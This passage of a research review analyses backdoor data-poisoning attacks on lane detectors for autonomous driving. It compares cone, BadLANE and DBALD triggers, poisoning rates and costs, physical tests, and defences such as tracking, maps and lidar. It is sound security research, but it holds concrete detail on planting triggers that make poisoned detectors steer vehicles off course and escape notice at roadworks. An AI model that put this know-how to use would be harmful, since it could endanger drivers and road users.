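Painting takes about six seconds per image, compared with one second for the older attacks. Liao and colleagues write that poisoning 1% of CULane, which they give as 177 images, takes about three minutes. At six seconds each, 177 images would take about 18 minutes. The full training set has 88,880 images, so 1% of it would be 889. The number 177 is 1% of one fifth of the dataset, so they may have trained the detectors on every fifth image. Even poisoning 10% of the full dataset would take only about 15 hours, and an attacker would need to do it only once.

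### An attacker who knows the detector

Han and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not know which kind of detector the customer would train. DBALD instead assumes an attacker who has the training data, knows the architecture of the victim's detector, and calculates the sensitivity maps with a trained network of the same architecture. A carmaker that uses a published model might reveal the architecture, but a data vendor would not normally learn it from an order for annotated images.

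To test how much depends on this knowledge, Liao and colleagues placed triggers using LaneATT's maps and then trained RESA on the images. In the offset attack on CULane, RESA's ASR was 69.37% with random positions, 71.49% with LaneATT's maps and 76.86% with its own maps. LaneATT's maps added 2.1 points over random positions, while RESA's own added 7.5. Liao and colleagues call this a notable degree of generalisation between models. They tested one pair of detectors and one attack, and they report no repeated runs, so the 2.1-point gain could be chance.

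An attacker who guesses the wrong architecture therefore loses most of the benefit of choosing the position, but the backdoor still works. Random placement gave 69.37%, about the same as the cone attack's 69.18% and BadLANE's 68.23% on the same task.

The comparison leaves out where the trigger appears when the car meets it. Liao and colleagues describe random placement "during poisoning" but do not say how they placed triggers in that trial's test images. On a road, real mud will match the calculated position only briefly, if ever, as the car approaches.

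### From highways to city streets

Most of the earlier results came from TuSimple, which covers quiet highways. Liao and colleagues also rebuilt the older attacks and tested them on CULane, which has crowded city roads, using a poisoning rate of 10% throughout. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) on LaneATT, with mud as the trigger for DBALD.

| Attack | TuSimple | CULane |
|---|---|---|
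| Cone attack | 89.22% | 63.73% |
| BadLANE | 89.51% | 54.56% |
| DBALD | 90.84% | 76.41% |

On TuSimple, the three attacks score within two points of each other. On CULane, all three score lower, and DBALD is clearly ahead. Liao and colleagues conclude that CULane is harder to attack because its scenes are more complex.

The averages exaggerate the difference between the datasets. The CULane averages include rotation, which scored lowest of the three false outputs for every attack in the table, while the TuSimple averages leave it out. Without rotation, the CULane averages would be 67.5% for the cone attack, 59.2% for BadLANE and 77.9% for DBALD.

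A larger problem is that LaneATT is worse at finding lanes in CULane than in TuSimple. Without any poison, its accuracy is 75.01% on CULane and 96.81% on TuSimple. With DBALD, LaneATT matched 74.19% of the points on the false lanes in the offset attack, and its accuracy on clean images was 74.20%. Clean accuracy is roughly the upper limit for the offset score, so the attack could hardly have scored higher.

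The offset scores can be rescaled as before, between the no-effect score and each poisoned model's clean accuracy. For TuSimple, a no-effect score of 53% still seems about right, because a white square in the corner scored 52.98% on ADNet. Nobody has published a no-effect score for CULane, but a tiny mud trigger scored 32.15% on LaneATT, so the no-effect score is probably between zero and about 32%.

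| Attack on LaneATT, 60-pixel offset | TuSimple, rescaled | CULane, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Cone attack | 86% | 78% to 88% |
| BadLANE | 85% | 53% to 73% |
| DBALD | 90% | about 100% |

By this estimate, the cone attack lost little or no effectiveness on city roads. Its published score fell from 90.27% to 63.71% mostly because LaneATT performs worse on CULane. BadLANE did become weaker, and DBALD may have become stronger.

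DBALD's lead over BadLANE on LaneATT seems to come more from the generated mud, which Liao and colleagues designed to be hard to spot, than from the search for a sensitive place to put it. Generated mud in random positions averaged 73.2% on CULane, almost 19 points above BadLANE, and using the sensitivity maps added only another three. On RESA, however, generated mud in random positions averaged 67.3%, slightly below BadLANE's 68.9%, so the whole lead depended on the maps.

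Liao and colleagues claim in their abstract that DBALD improves on existing methods by an average of 10.87 percentage points. The closest match in their results is DBALD's average lead of 10.7 points over BadLANE on CULane, across the four detectors. DBALD's average lead over the cone attack, which is stronger than BadLANE on CULane, is 6.0 points.

### Why did the cones beat BadLANE?

On CULane, the cone attack had a higher average than BadLANE on all four detectors. This is surprising because the 2024 BadLANE paper found that the cones failed when they moved or the light changed, and it reported similar tendencies on CULane.

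| Detector, CULane average | Cone attack | BadLANE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 63.73% | 54.56% | 9.2 points |
| ADNet | 63.34% | 54.57% | 8.8 points |
| SCNN | 67.07% | 66.39% | 0.7 points |
| RESA | 69.07% | 68.85% | 0.2 points |

The cones have a consistent advantage over BadLANE only on LaneATT. The differences for SCNN and RESA are too small to interpret without repeated training runs. For ADNet, nearly all of the difference comes from the disappearance attack, where the cones scored 59.47% and BadLANE 36.61%. On the other two tasks, the two were within about two points.

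BadLANE did not perform best in Liao and colleagues' later comparison because its advantage was resistance to changes, which they did not test. They put the cones in the same prescribed place, beside the boundary of the adjacent lane, and their main comparison includes no separate trials with a moved trigger or simulated weather. CULane's photographs vary a great deal, but a cone pasted in the usual place has much the same pixels even in a night scene. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* also shows cones and BadLANE performing almost equally when nothing changes, at 94.18% and 94.43% on LaneATT and 96.13% and 96.37% on RESA.

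This explains a tie but not BadLANE's nine-point loss on LaneATT. The rest may be due to Liao and colleagues' reimplementation of BadLANE. Their description of it does not mention BadLANE's generator, which added about ten points in the 2024 trials when the weather and light changed. CULane has many scenes with darkness or glare, so a version without the generator would probably do worse there too.

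The faint speckle that LaneATT receives from BadLANE's scattered pixels may also be harder to learn on city streets. The speckle is one of the few unusual things in a picture of an empty highway, but a city street is full of small textures. A solid cone would stand out in both. If so, the original BadLANE trigger has the same weakness as the rebuilt version. Running the original code on CULane, with and without changes to the scene, would show whether it does.

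### Night and distance

Liao and colleagues compared DBALD's two triggers in four lighting conditions, using the offset attack on CULane. The table shows their results averaged over the four detectors.

| Light | Mud | Cones |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Shadow | 70.8% | 71.0% |
| Strong highlights | 71.8% | 70.0% |
| Night | 66.1% | 69.3% |

In ordinary daylight, cones and mud work about equally well as triggers. At night, cones do better on every detector, by 2.7 to 3.9 points, which Liao and colleagues attribute to cones being easier to see in the dark than mud.

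RESA's general trouble with dark roads is enough to explain the drop in ASR at night, so the backdoor is not necessarily weaker there. From normal light to night, the detector's accuracy on clean images fell by 7.4 points, while its ASR fell by 4.8 points with mud and 1.8 with cones. The night tests also used triggers that a generator had added to photographs, and real mud or a reflective cone might look quite different under headlights.

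The trigger's size affects the attack more than lighting does. With mud on LaneATT, the ASR was 32.15% for a 10 × 10 trigger, just over 50% for 20 × 20, 74.19% for the standard 40 × 40, and 70.62% for 50 × 50. With the example camera from earlier, a patch 70 centimetres wide is 10 pixels wide at 70 metres, 20 at 35 metres and 40 at 17.5 metres. As a car approached, the trigger would therefore have hardly any effect at first, then an increasingly strong one over the last few dozen metres.

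This assumes that one detector responds to all these sizes, which the trial may not have tested. Liao and colleagues attribute the lower score at 50 × 50 to a fall in clean accuracy. The trigger's size in the test images cannot change a detector's accuracy on clean images, so they probably trained a separate detector for each size. The 32.15% would then be evidence that small triggers are hard to learn, and weaker evidence of how a detector trained on 40-pixel patches reacts to a distant patch.

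The poisoning rate made surprisingly little difference. On LaneATT, the ASR was 64.27% with 1% of the images poisoned, 72.24% with 3% and 74.19% with 10%. An attacker who wanted to avoid notice could therefore poison 3% instead of 10% and lose about two percentage points of ASR. With 1% poisoned, DBALD matched the offset score that the cone attack reached with 10%.

### Cones that nobody planted

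The 2022 attack used two cones in an unusual arrangement so that ordinary roadworks would not activate the backdoor. DBALD's prompt specifies one small traffic cone. Liao and colleagues mention that an attacker could choose a cone with a distinctive shape or colour, but cones of two different shapes and colours served as triggers in their photographs of real roads.

They tried to keep accidental activations rare by filtering the triggers with LPIPS, which uses a trained neural network to measure how different two images look. Each new trigger must differ by more than 0.15 from the harmless patterns in the clean data and by less than 0.15 from the other triggers. They had only 129 images with cone-like shapes to use as the harmless patterns.

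With this threshold, Liao and colleagues report a false-positive rate "as low as 8.2%" on clean datasets such as TuSimple. This appears to be the rate at which the LPIPS rule classifies a harmless pattern as a trigger, not the rate at which a poisoned detector draws the lanes wrongly on ordinary roads. If 8.2% of TuSimple's images had activated a 60-pixel shift, clean accuracy would have dropped by more than three points, but none of the four detectors poisoned with mud lost more than 1.5 points. There is no comparable number for detectors poisoned with cones.

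Another problem is that the filter only controls which cones the attacker paints. The network never receives the 0.15 rule and may respond to any cone of roughly the right size. The 129 images could counter this if they were in the training set, because their annotations are correct. But poisoning 10% of even a fifth of CULane would produce about 1,780 images, more than 13 times as many.

Lower clean accuracy may be a sign of accidental activation. The rebuilt cone attack lowered the four detectors' clean accuracy by 2.5 to 7.6 points on CULane, but by at most 1.6 points on TuSimple, which probably has fewer cones. However, the cones on CULane's Beijing streets cannot explain losses of that size if cone-like shapes are just as rare in the test images. The white square also lowered ADNet's clean accuracy by 5.9 points, although no street scene has a white square in the corner of the picture.

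A row of cones at roadworks could keep the backdoor active along the whole site, with workers beside the road, whereas an attacker's single cone is in view for a second or two at city speeds. If cones stood every ten metres along the edge of a lane, a passing car with the example camera would always have two of them between 15 and 35 metres ahead, where they would look about 20 to 47 pixels high.

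Ordinary test data would probably not reveal this. *WZPlanner* (2026), a study of path planning through roadworks, reports that common driving datasets include cones and barriers but relatively few scenes of roadworks. *ROADWork* (2024) is a better source, with images and videos from 18 US cities. The comparison of clean and poisoned detectors suggested for muddy roads would also work on its images, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

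Even then, a developer might misread the errors. Cones and barrels change where a car can drive, as *WorkDrive* (2026) points out, and the temporary lanes may not follow the painted lines. Self-driving cars already struggle in work zones, so a poisoned detector's errors there would look ordinary. Clean detectors also make mistakes near harmless things. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which shares four of BadLANE's five authors, found that simulated shadows, reflections and similar effects lowered detectors' accuracy by 5.27% on average. A poisoned detector that loses a few points of accuracy near cones would not stand out without a clean one to compare it with.

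Frequent failures at roadworks could still lead the developer to collect more pictures of cones, label them correctly and retrain the detector, which might weaken the backdoor without anyone knowing it was there.

### Attacks since March 2026

Nobody appears to have published a new backdoor attack on lane detectors between March and early October 2026. Researchers have instead attacked a related task, online map construction, in which a network combines several camera views into an overhead map of lane dividers and road boundaries.

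Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, also use a diffusion model, but they do not alter the training data. Their system, MIRAGE, searches for plausible shadows, wet patches and road textures that make an unpoisoned network fail. The attacker needs full access to the mapping network during the search, even more than DBALD assumes. On MapTR, a widely used mapping network, MIRAGE suppressed 57.7% of road-boundary detections and, in a separate attack, added an average of 1.88 false boundaries per scene. The team then chalked the main lines of MIRAGE's patterns on a closed road, and the mapping errors were in the predicted direction.

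Like DBALD, *TwinIR* (2026), another attack on mapping networks, focuses on position. Disturbing one boundary at one point can fail because the network recovers the road's shape from an undisturbed boundary, so TwinIR adds a second position when that helps. DBALD has less need for a second position because its false annotations teach the network to move or remove every boundary at once.

*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), an earlier paper on attacking mapping, argues against cone triggers on practical grounds, since objects on the road may break traffic laws and people easily notice and remove them. The objection is fair for a cone in a live lane but much weaker for mud, and the attacker may need the cone there for only a few minutes.

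Backdoor research has moved on to larger driving models. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses graffiti and text in another language to trigger a backdoor in models that process both images and language. *BadDreamer* (2026) targets networks that predict the next frames of a driving video. Its poisoned clips show a delivery rider in yellow who is missing from the later frames, so the network learns to predict a clear road when the rider appears. The attacker adjusts the rider's size and position in each frame to match the scene's movement. DBALD adds its cones and mud to single photographs, so its training images never show the same trigger growing and shifting as the car approaches.

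## 2022 to 2026: tests on vehicles and real roads

The results so far come mostly from edited photographs. Outdoors, a cone casts a shadow, and the camera adds its own colours and blur. A vehicle that steers wrongly also changes what its camera records next. Three teams have tested their triggers with real objects, but only two used vehicles.

| | 2022, two cones | 2024, BadLANE | 2025, DBALD |
|---|---|---|---|
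| Vehicle | Baidu Apollo car, Weston robot | JetBot, a small robot | none, only photographs |
| Site | campus car park and road | indoor model road | four closed roads |
| Number of tests | no figure | 180 runs | 100 images with cones, 50 with mud |
| Control | unpoisoned detector | poisoned detector without trigger | none |
| Measure | pictures and videos | robot leaves its lane | attack success rate (ASR) |

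### Two cones on a campus

Han and colleagues ran their tests on an Apollo D-Kit, a development car that runs Baidu's driving software, and an unmanned ground vehicle made by Weston Robot. The trigger was a pair of real traffic cones, like the pair in their training images.

In the team's most striking test, the robot ran SCNN with a backdoor from the clean-annotation attack. Near the cones, the detector marked a left turn where the road turned right, and the robot turned left and hit trees at the roadside. This shows that a real object can trigger a false lane detection that steers a vehicle off the road. However, the team had chosen a case that favoured the attack. On TuSimple images, when SCNN detected right turns as left turns, the average rotation angle was 34.9 degrees, the largest average in the study.

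Han and colleagues do not report the number of drives, the speed or the success rate, so the backdoor in their video may have worked every time or on as few as one drive in ten. They describe where the robot went, but for the Apollo car they provide only pictures and a video.

Han and colleagues' project page lists videos of an unpoisoned detector and of the attack at the same two sites. This is the right kind of control, because if an unpoisoned SCNN follows the bend with the cones in place and a poisoned one does not, the poisoning explains the difference. Neither of the later teams reports a similar control. Other videos show SCNN trained with 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 poisoned images, also without a score.

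The paper also includes pictures of detections made with the cones at several distances from the camera. They suggest that the original version of the backdoor tolerated some change in the cones' position, although a few selected pictures cannot show how much. In contrast, the 2024 retest found that moving the cones almost disabled the backdoor.

### A small robot and mud stickers

*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* reports the only physical test with a published count of runs. Zhang and colleagues put a LaneATT model with the BadLANE backdoor on a JetBot, an open-source robot built around a small Nvidia computer. A simple control program kept the robot between two lane lines at 1 km/h on a straight stretch of indoor model road. They counted a run as a successful attack if the robot left its lane.

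The team compared a clean road, a road with five A4-sized mud stickers placed at random, and a camera lens with dirt on up to 10% of its surface. They ran each condition 20 times with a level camera, 20 times with the camera tilted 30 degrees down, and 20 times with a level camera in brighter light. The table shows their percentages as numbers of runs. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the total reasonably well.

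| Robot left its lane | Level camera | Tilted camera | Brighter light | Total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean road and lens | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 4 of 60 | 3% to 16% |
| Mud stickers | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 55 of 60 | 82% to 96% |
| Dirty lens | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 49 of 60 | 70% to 89% |

Twenty runs are enough to show a large effect but not to measure it precisely. The best result, 19 of 20 (95%), is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 76% to 99%. The three columns differ by only one or two runs, which is too few to mean much. Even the gap between stickers and a dirty lens could be due to chance. The range also assumes that the runs were independent, which is doubtful for five stickers on one stretch of road.

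The difference between 4 and 55 runs is certainly not due to chance. It shows that mud stickers made this robot leave its lane, but not that the backdoor was the cause. The clean runs used the same poisoned detector without a trigger, and Zhang and colleagues report no runs that tested an unpoisoned LaneATT with the stickers or the dirty lens.

The lack of a test with an unpoisoned detector matters more here than it would for cones beside a lane, because the stickers and the dirt may themselves hide the lane lines. The team does not give the width of the model lane, but on a road built for a small robot, an A4 sheet could cover part of a line. Dirt on a lens is too close to be in focus, so it blurs across the picture and may hide the lines too. It may also cover far more of the image than the trigger did in training. A tenth of a TuSimple image is about 92,000 pixels, and the training trigger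 had 900. Sixty more runs with an unpoisoned detector and the stickers, and another 60 with the dirty lens, would have shown whether either causes errors without a backdoor.

There is indirect evidence that the backdoor contributed. Before the robot trial, Zhang and colleagues pasted pictures of ten mud patterns, none used in training, into test images. The poisoned detectors responded to these about as strongly as to the scattered brown pixels, and a printed sticker is not very different from a pasted picture.

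The measure of success also counts a robot that simply lost the road the same as one that followed the attacker's false lane. The paper does not specify which false output the team had trained into this detector, so readers cannot tell where the attack was meant to steer the robot.

The indoor road's lighting and the robot's low speed also made the test easier. The "highlight" condition was about 1,000 lux, while direct sunlight can reach 100,000. If a camera takes 20 frames a second, the robot moves 1.4 centimetres between frames at 1 km/h, while a car at 45 miles per hour moves a metre. A trigger that passes a car's camera in a second would stay in front of the robot for much longer.

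### Photographs from closed roads

Liao and colleagues tested their triggers outdoors again, on four closed roads. They took 100 images of two kinds of cone, by day and by night and at various places along the road. On these images, the poisoned LaneATT, trained to shift the lanes by 60 pixels, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 57%. With mud as the trigger, the ASR was 62% on 50 images. These rates were lower than those on edited images, which the team attributes to not having retrained the detector on pictures from these roads.

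They then used software to add rain, blur or an obstruction to the 100 cone images. The ASR fell to 45% with rain, 48% with blur and 49% with an obstruction. Because these conditions were simulated on photographs of real cones, the results provide little evidence of how a wet lens or a wet road would affect the backdoor.

It is unclear whether the percentages count lane points or images. The paper's ASR for an offset normally counts lane points, and its main tables give those scores to two decimals. But all five figures here are whole numbers, which counting images would produce. For example, 57 successes in 100 images would give 57%, and 31 in 50 would give 62%.

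If they count images, the 95% intervals are about 47% to 66% for cones and 48% to 74% for mud, so neither trigger is clearly better. The result would be fairly strong evidence that real objects activate the backdoor, because a detector without the backdoor should rarely shift the lanes by the attacker's chosen amount. But its strength would depend on how closely a detection had to match the false lane, which Liao and colleagues don't specify.

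If they count lane points, the result depends on the no-effect score. The TuSimple value of 53% cannot apply to these photographs, or the scores of 45% to 49% would fall well below the floor. For CULane, the earlier estimate was somewhere between zero and 32%. Assuming that range, and the model's clean accuracy of 74% on CULane, the 57% rescales to between 59% and 77%. The 45% in simulated rain rescales to between 31% and 61%. Liao and colleagues call the drop slight, but at the lower end the backdoor would have lost almost half its effect. (Rain would also make LaneATT less accurate in general, which could account for some of the loss.)

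The paper does not report photographing the same roads again without the cones, or running an unpoisoned LaneATT on the existing photographs. Either control would have required little extra work.

### How long the detector has to be wrong

Even with good scoring, a test on a single photograph cannot show whether a car would leave its lane, because that depends on how many frames in a row the network gets wrong.

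The steering limit in the system that Sato and colleagues examined keeps the effect of one wrong frame to 0.3 millimetres at 45 miles per hour, but the effect builds up quickly. If every frame is wrong in the same direction, the wheel angle grows with each frame, the car's heading changes faster and faster, and the sideways movement adds up roughly as

0.3 mm × (1² + 2² + 3² + … + n²)

where n is the number of wrong frames. Ten frames, or half a second at 20 frames a second, give about 12 centimetres. Nineteen frames give 74 centimetres, just past the 73.5 at which the car touches the lane line. This is a rough upper bound because it assumes that the system steers as hard as its limit allows. It agrees reasonably well with the 0.9 seconds that the dirty-road patch needed in simulation.

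With the example camera, a trigger 70 centimetres wide may look large enough to activate DBALD's backdoor from about 35 metres away. A car travelling at 45 miles per hour gets from there to ten metres from the trigger in about 25 frames. Suppose the backdoor works in 57% of those frames, or 14. If the 14 are consecutive, the car has moved about 30 centimetres sideways by the last one, and its wheels are still turned, so it will go further before the system can correct it. If they alternate with correct frames, the system keeps steering back and the car may barely leave its course.

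At the same success rate, the car may leave its lane if the attack succeeds in many consecutive frames, or wobble slightly if the successes are scattered. Long runs are more likely because neighbouring frames look alike. But as the car drifts, the cone also moves sideways in the image, and a backdoor that responds only to a cone in one position might stop working.

### Accuracy and driving

Sato and Chen have compared single-image scores with simulated driving results more thoroughly than any backdoor researcher has. Because they tested adversarial patches and lines, their figures do not apply to backdoors, but backdoor studies should expect a similar gap between image scores and driving results.

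Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, scored four detectors on TuSimple images and then had each one steer a simulated car through recorded drives from a different dataset, comma2k19. They later annotated 2,000 comma2k19 frames by hand to measure accuracy and driving on the same roads. The table shows the accuracy and driving results together.

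| Detector | Line on road: points correct (TuSimple) | Line on road: runs pushed off course (comma2k19) | Patch: points correct (comma2k19) | Patch: average greatest drift (comma2k19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 78% | 90% | 51% | 0.72 m |
| SCNN | 72% | 58% | 68% | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 58% | 83% | 60% | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 68% | 30% | 59% | 0.38 m |

In the first pair of columns, LaneATT has the highest detection accuracy but the worst driving results. Sato and Chen made this reversal the main finding of the 2021 paper. The mismatch is smaller in the second pair, where both measurements come from the same drives. LaneATT ranks last on both, and the two rankings match apart from PolyLaneNet. The attack also differs between the pairs, but the change of dataset probably caused part of the 2021 reversal. Sato and Chen suspected that LaneATT had overfitted to TuSimple's bright,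 high-contrast images.

PolyLaneNet is a good example of why accuracy misleads. Its misplaced lines tend to stay parallel to the real ones, so a car can still follow them. Pixels are a poor unit for measuring the error, but Sato and Chen found that measuring it as a distance in a view from above was also an unreliable way to predict how well the car would drive.

A proposed substitute for a full simulation requires less computation. The simulated car steers by the detector's output for one frame, then follows the true centre of the lane for the next few. The score is the car's greatest distance from the centre, divided by the number of frames. When the detector was under attack, this score correlated with drift in the full simulation at 0.93 to 0.97, depending on the detector.

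Such a score could turn photographs like those of Liao and colleagues into estimates of drift in metres, given measurements of the camera's geometry and the lane's true position. It would probably predict less well than those correlations suggest, because Sato and Chen computed it on frames recorded after the attack had already pushed the car off course. The car's earlier drift therefore affected both measurements, but it would not affect a photograph taken from the middle of the lane.

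The direction in which the car drifts also matters. *EPSM* (2025) proposes a safety score that averages the sideways error along the detected lane and compares it with a threshold based on the lane and vehicle widths. If the error is large, the score also accounts for how fast the car could hit oncoming traffic. With the example camera, a 60-pixel offset produces an average error of about a metre between three and 30 metres ahead. The ASR is the same whether that error takes the car onto a hard shoulder or into the opposite lane.

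### Tracking, maps and other sensors

A driving system can combine each new frame with its previous estimate of the lane. If it gives the previous estimate a weight of 80% and the new frame 20%, one false frame moves the estimate by a fifth of the false shift, five in a row move it by 67%, and ten by 89%. This smoothing reduces brief errors but only delays a lasting one, and it delays the recovery by as much. If the backdoor works in 57% of frames at random, the estimate settles at around 57% of the shift, which could still be enough to take the car off course.

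A stricter tracker could reject any lane that jumps by 60 pixels between frames, but only briefly, because real lanes also move in the image when the car changes lane or the road forks. If the trigger were dirt on the lens, it would stay in view until the tracker had to accept the shifted lane.

Maps provide a more independent check. Sato and Chen suggest combining the camera with a high-definition map and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They say this is common in highly automated cars such as Waymo's, though in 2021 they considered lidar too expensive for ordinary cars. If a car's position is known to within a few tens of centimetres, its software could flag a detected lane that lies 1.8 metres from the mapped one.

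This defence is harder to use against cone triggers because temporary lanes at roadworks often differ from the map. A sensible system might therefore rely more on its camera when it detects cones, which is when a poisoned detector would be wrong. The map may also not be independent of lane detectors, since they help to produce high-definition maps. A poisoned detector could add a false lane to the map if the survey car passed a trigger.

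Lidar can detect kerbs, barriers and trees regardless of the lane detector's output. It might have stopped the Weston robot before the collision, but it would find no obstacle if a vehicle steered into an empty opposite lane. None of the three backdoor papers reports a test in which tracking, a map or a second sensor checked the detected lanes. The JetBot's control program used the detected lines directly, so its results are closer to a worst case than to how a typical car would behave.

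### Lane detectors in driving systems

The attacks matter to a real car only if it steers by a lane detector trained on poisoned annotations. In 2022, Han and colleagues listed Apollo among the systems with a segmentation detector. The same year, Sato and Chen classified OpenPilot as a curve-fitting system and, based on earlier reverse engineering, the Tesla Model S as a segmentation system. They called the division into detector, controller and steering the industry standard, but noted that researchers had also built single networks that handled the whole task.

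These descriptions are at least four years old, and driving software changes with every release, so they are not evidence of how Apollo, OpenPilot or Tesla's cars steer in 2026. They are also limited evidence about the attacks. Sato and Chen connected published research detectors to OpenPilot's controller and did not test OpenPilot's own detector in that comparison. The backdoor teams also trained research models, and none of the researchers poisoned the training data of a commercial car.

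If a single network plans a path directly from camera images, a false lane annotation would not directly affect steering unless the network also trained on lane annotations. An attacker would have to corrupt the data the network learns to plan paths from, such as recordings of human driving. A cone could still serve as the trigger, but the poisoned example would need a believable false drive rather than just a few changed lane positions.

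## 2022 to 2026: which detector architectures proved vulnerable

Researchers have published backdoor tests of seven lane detectors in three papers. SCNN and RESA classify pixels, LaneATT and ADNet adjust candidate lines, the two versions of UltraFast choose among grid cells, and PolyLaneNet fits a curve. All seven learned at least one backdoor. The papers' findings differ on which designs are most vulnerable, and their scores need separate tables because they use different measures.

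### The 2022 order and its reversal

Han and colleagues attacked one detector from each family. The table gives average rotation angles on images with cones. The poison-annotation column averages results from five models, trained with 20 to 100 poisoned images. L2R makes a left turn look like a right turn, and R2L does the opposite.

| Detector | No poison | Poison-annotation | Clean-annotation, L2R | Clean-annotation, R2L |
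|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 25.7° | 21.3° | 22.4° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 24.0° | 21.5° | 21.3° |
| SCNN | 1.2° | 23.1° | 26.8° | 34.9° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 18.5° | 30.3° | 23.3° |

The rows are ordered from most to least affected by the poison-annotation attack. The order reverses under L2R and changes again under R2L.

Han and colleagues conclude that LaneATT, PolyLaneNet and SCNN are the most vulnerable to the poison-annotation attack. UltraFast has the lowest average error, but the gap narrowed as the number of poisoned images increased. With 100 poisoned images, UltraFast's error reached 20.8 degrees, while the other three were between 24.6 and 25.4. On the only image for which the paper gives an angle for each detector, UltraFast was off by 33 degrees and PolyLaneNet by 31.

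Some of UltraFast's deficit could also come from the measure, which depends on where the predicted lane ends. In the earlier invented example, the false path ends 200 pixels to the left at row 300 and scores 25 degrees. If that path is a parabola and another detector draws the same curve but stops at row 400, its end point is only 116 pixels to the left and it scores 20 degrees. The two detectors would have learned the same false lane, but their scores would differ by 5 degrees, which is about the gap between UltraFast and the others.

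The clean-annotation columns are even harder to compare. The attacker must prepare each image for a particular input size and scaling function, so the four detectors presumably trained on four different sets of files. PolyLaneNet's fourfold reduction should have made its images the easiest to prepare, yet its angles are among the lowest. The choice of roads can't explain the order either, because sharper bends should raise every detector's angle, and switching from L2R to R2L raised SCNN's angle by eight degrees but lowered UltraFast's by seven. With only one training run for each setting, some of these differences may be due to chance.

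### PolyLaneNet and rotated lanes

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested RESA instead of SCNN, and the second version of UltraFast instead of the first. The table shows BadLANE's attack success rate (ASR) on TuSimple for a 60-pixel offset, averaged over the test conditions.

| Detector | BadLANE, average ASR |
|---|---|
| RESA | 95.16% |
| LaneATT | 92.78% |
| UltraFast, version 2 | 91.69% |
| PolyLaneNet | 83.35% |

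PolyLaneNet looks clearly more resistant than the other detectors, but it is also the least accurate, which limits its score. Rescaling each score between the no-effect score of 53% and the detector's clean accuracy (about 89% for PolyLaneNet and 95% for LaneATT) gives 84% for PolyLaneNet and 95% for LaneATT. If the backdoor had worked equally well in both, PolyLaneNet would still have scored only about 87% before rescaling. Its lower accuracy therefore accounts for nearly six of the nine points between the two detectors' original scores.

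On the rotation task, by contrast, BadLANE beat the two corner triggers on PolyLaneNet by only six or seven points, or less than a quarter when rescaled. The corner triggers probably had no effect. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that rotated lanes are hard for a polynomial to fit.

PolyLaneNet describes each lane boundary with a cubic polynomial, which can still fit a straight or gently curved boundary after an attacker rotates it. The fit is exact for a straight boundary. If a boundary bends 100 pixels sideways over 400 rows and the attacker rotates it by 4.5 degrees, a cubic still matches the result to well within a pixel. In the 2022 experiment, PolyLaneNet drew lanes that were rotated by 24 degrees on average.

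A better version of the conjecture is that the rotation is hard for the network to learn. An offset adds 60 to the coefficient a₀ for every lane and changes nothing else, while a rotation changes several coefficients by amounts that depend on the lane. Rotating a boundary that is vertical in the image by 4.5 degrees changes a₁ by about 0.08. For a boundary at 45 degrees, a₁ changes by 0.15 or 0.17, depending on the direction of rotation, and a₀ must also change to keep the starting point in place.

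The scoring adds to the difficulty. A boundary that runs straight up the picture must rise about 250 rows before the rotated and true versions are 20 pixels apart, so only its distant part shows whether the backdoor worked. If PolyLaneNet is less accurate there than elsewhere, its score will be lower.

Detectors that don't predict polynomial coefficients can also score lower for rotation than for the offset. RESA predicts a map of pixels, and in the tests of DBALD by Liao and colleagues on CULane, it scored 76.86% for the offset but 65.15% for a 9-degree rotation. The other three detectors scored one to three points lower for rotation.

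### Why the corner patches failed

In 2022, the cone trigger worked on PolyLaneNet, but the white square and the blended picture in the bottom right corner failed. Trigger size is unlikely to explain the difference. Liao and colleagues later tested a square and cones that each covered 900 pixels, and the cones still worked better on all four of their detectors. For the offset attack on TuSimple, the cones' advantage ranged from 13 points on ADNet to 29 on SCNN.

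The trigger's position seems a better explanation. The cones stood beside a lane boundary, in a part of the image that any lane detector relies on heavily. The corner rarely contains anything that helps to find a lane, so a network can learn early in training to ignore it.

The designs differ in how much they rely on features from the corner of the image, where the white square is placed. Some of LaneATT's candidate lines start in or near that corner, so the square's features would directly affect their scores. ADNet builds its candidates from predicted starting points, few of which would fall in the corner, and on TuSimple the square apparently had no effect on its offset score. PolyLaneNet has no candidate lines and computes every curve from the whole image, so one small patch may have little effect. This explanation fits the scores, but nobody has tested it by retraining PolyLaneNet with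 the square moved from the corner to the lane boundary.

Random cropping could have the same effect. Developers often crop training images at random to make a network less sensitive to position. Cropping a 1280 × 720 image to 90% of its width and height at a random place completely removes a 30-pixel square in the corner about nine times in ten. The network would then train on most of the images poisoned with the square with a false annotation and no trigger. Cones beside the car's own lane would nearly always remain in the image. Differences in training settings rather than architecture could therefore explain why one detector learned the square and another did not.

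### Is ADNet resistant?

Liao and colleagues tested two anchor-based and two segmentation detectors, all with the same ResNet-34 backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. This makes their comparison fairer than the earlier ones, because differences in the backbone cannot explain the results. The table shows results for DBALD with mud as the trigger. The clean accuracy figures are for the poisoned models on the dataset named.

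| Detector | CULane, clean accuracy | CULane, average ASR | CULane, offset | TuSimple, clean accuracy | TuSimple, offset | TuSimple, disappearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 74.20% | 76.41% | 74.19% | 95.72% | 91.63% | 90.04% |
| ADNet | 82.37% | 66.50% | 68.17% | 96.61% | 72.07% | 89.24% |
| SCNN | 68.75% | 70.74% | 68.69% | 92.28% | 91.29% | 95.78% |
| RESA | 77.39% | 73.39% | 76.86% | 96.67% | 94.28% | 96.57% |

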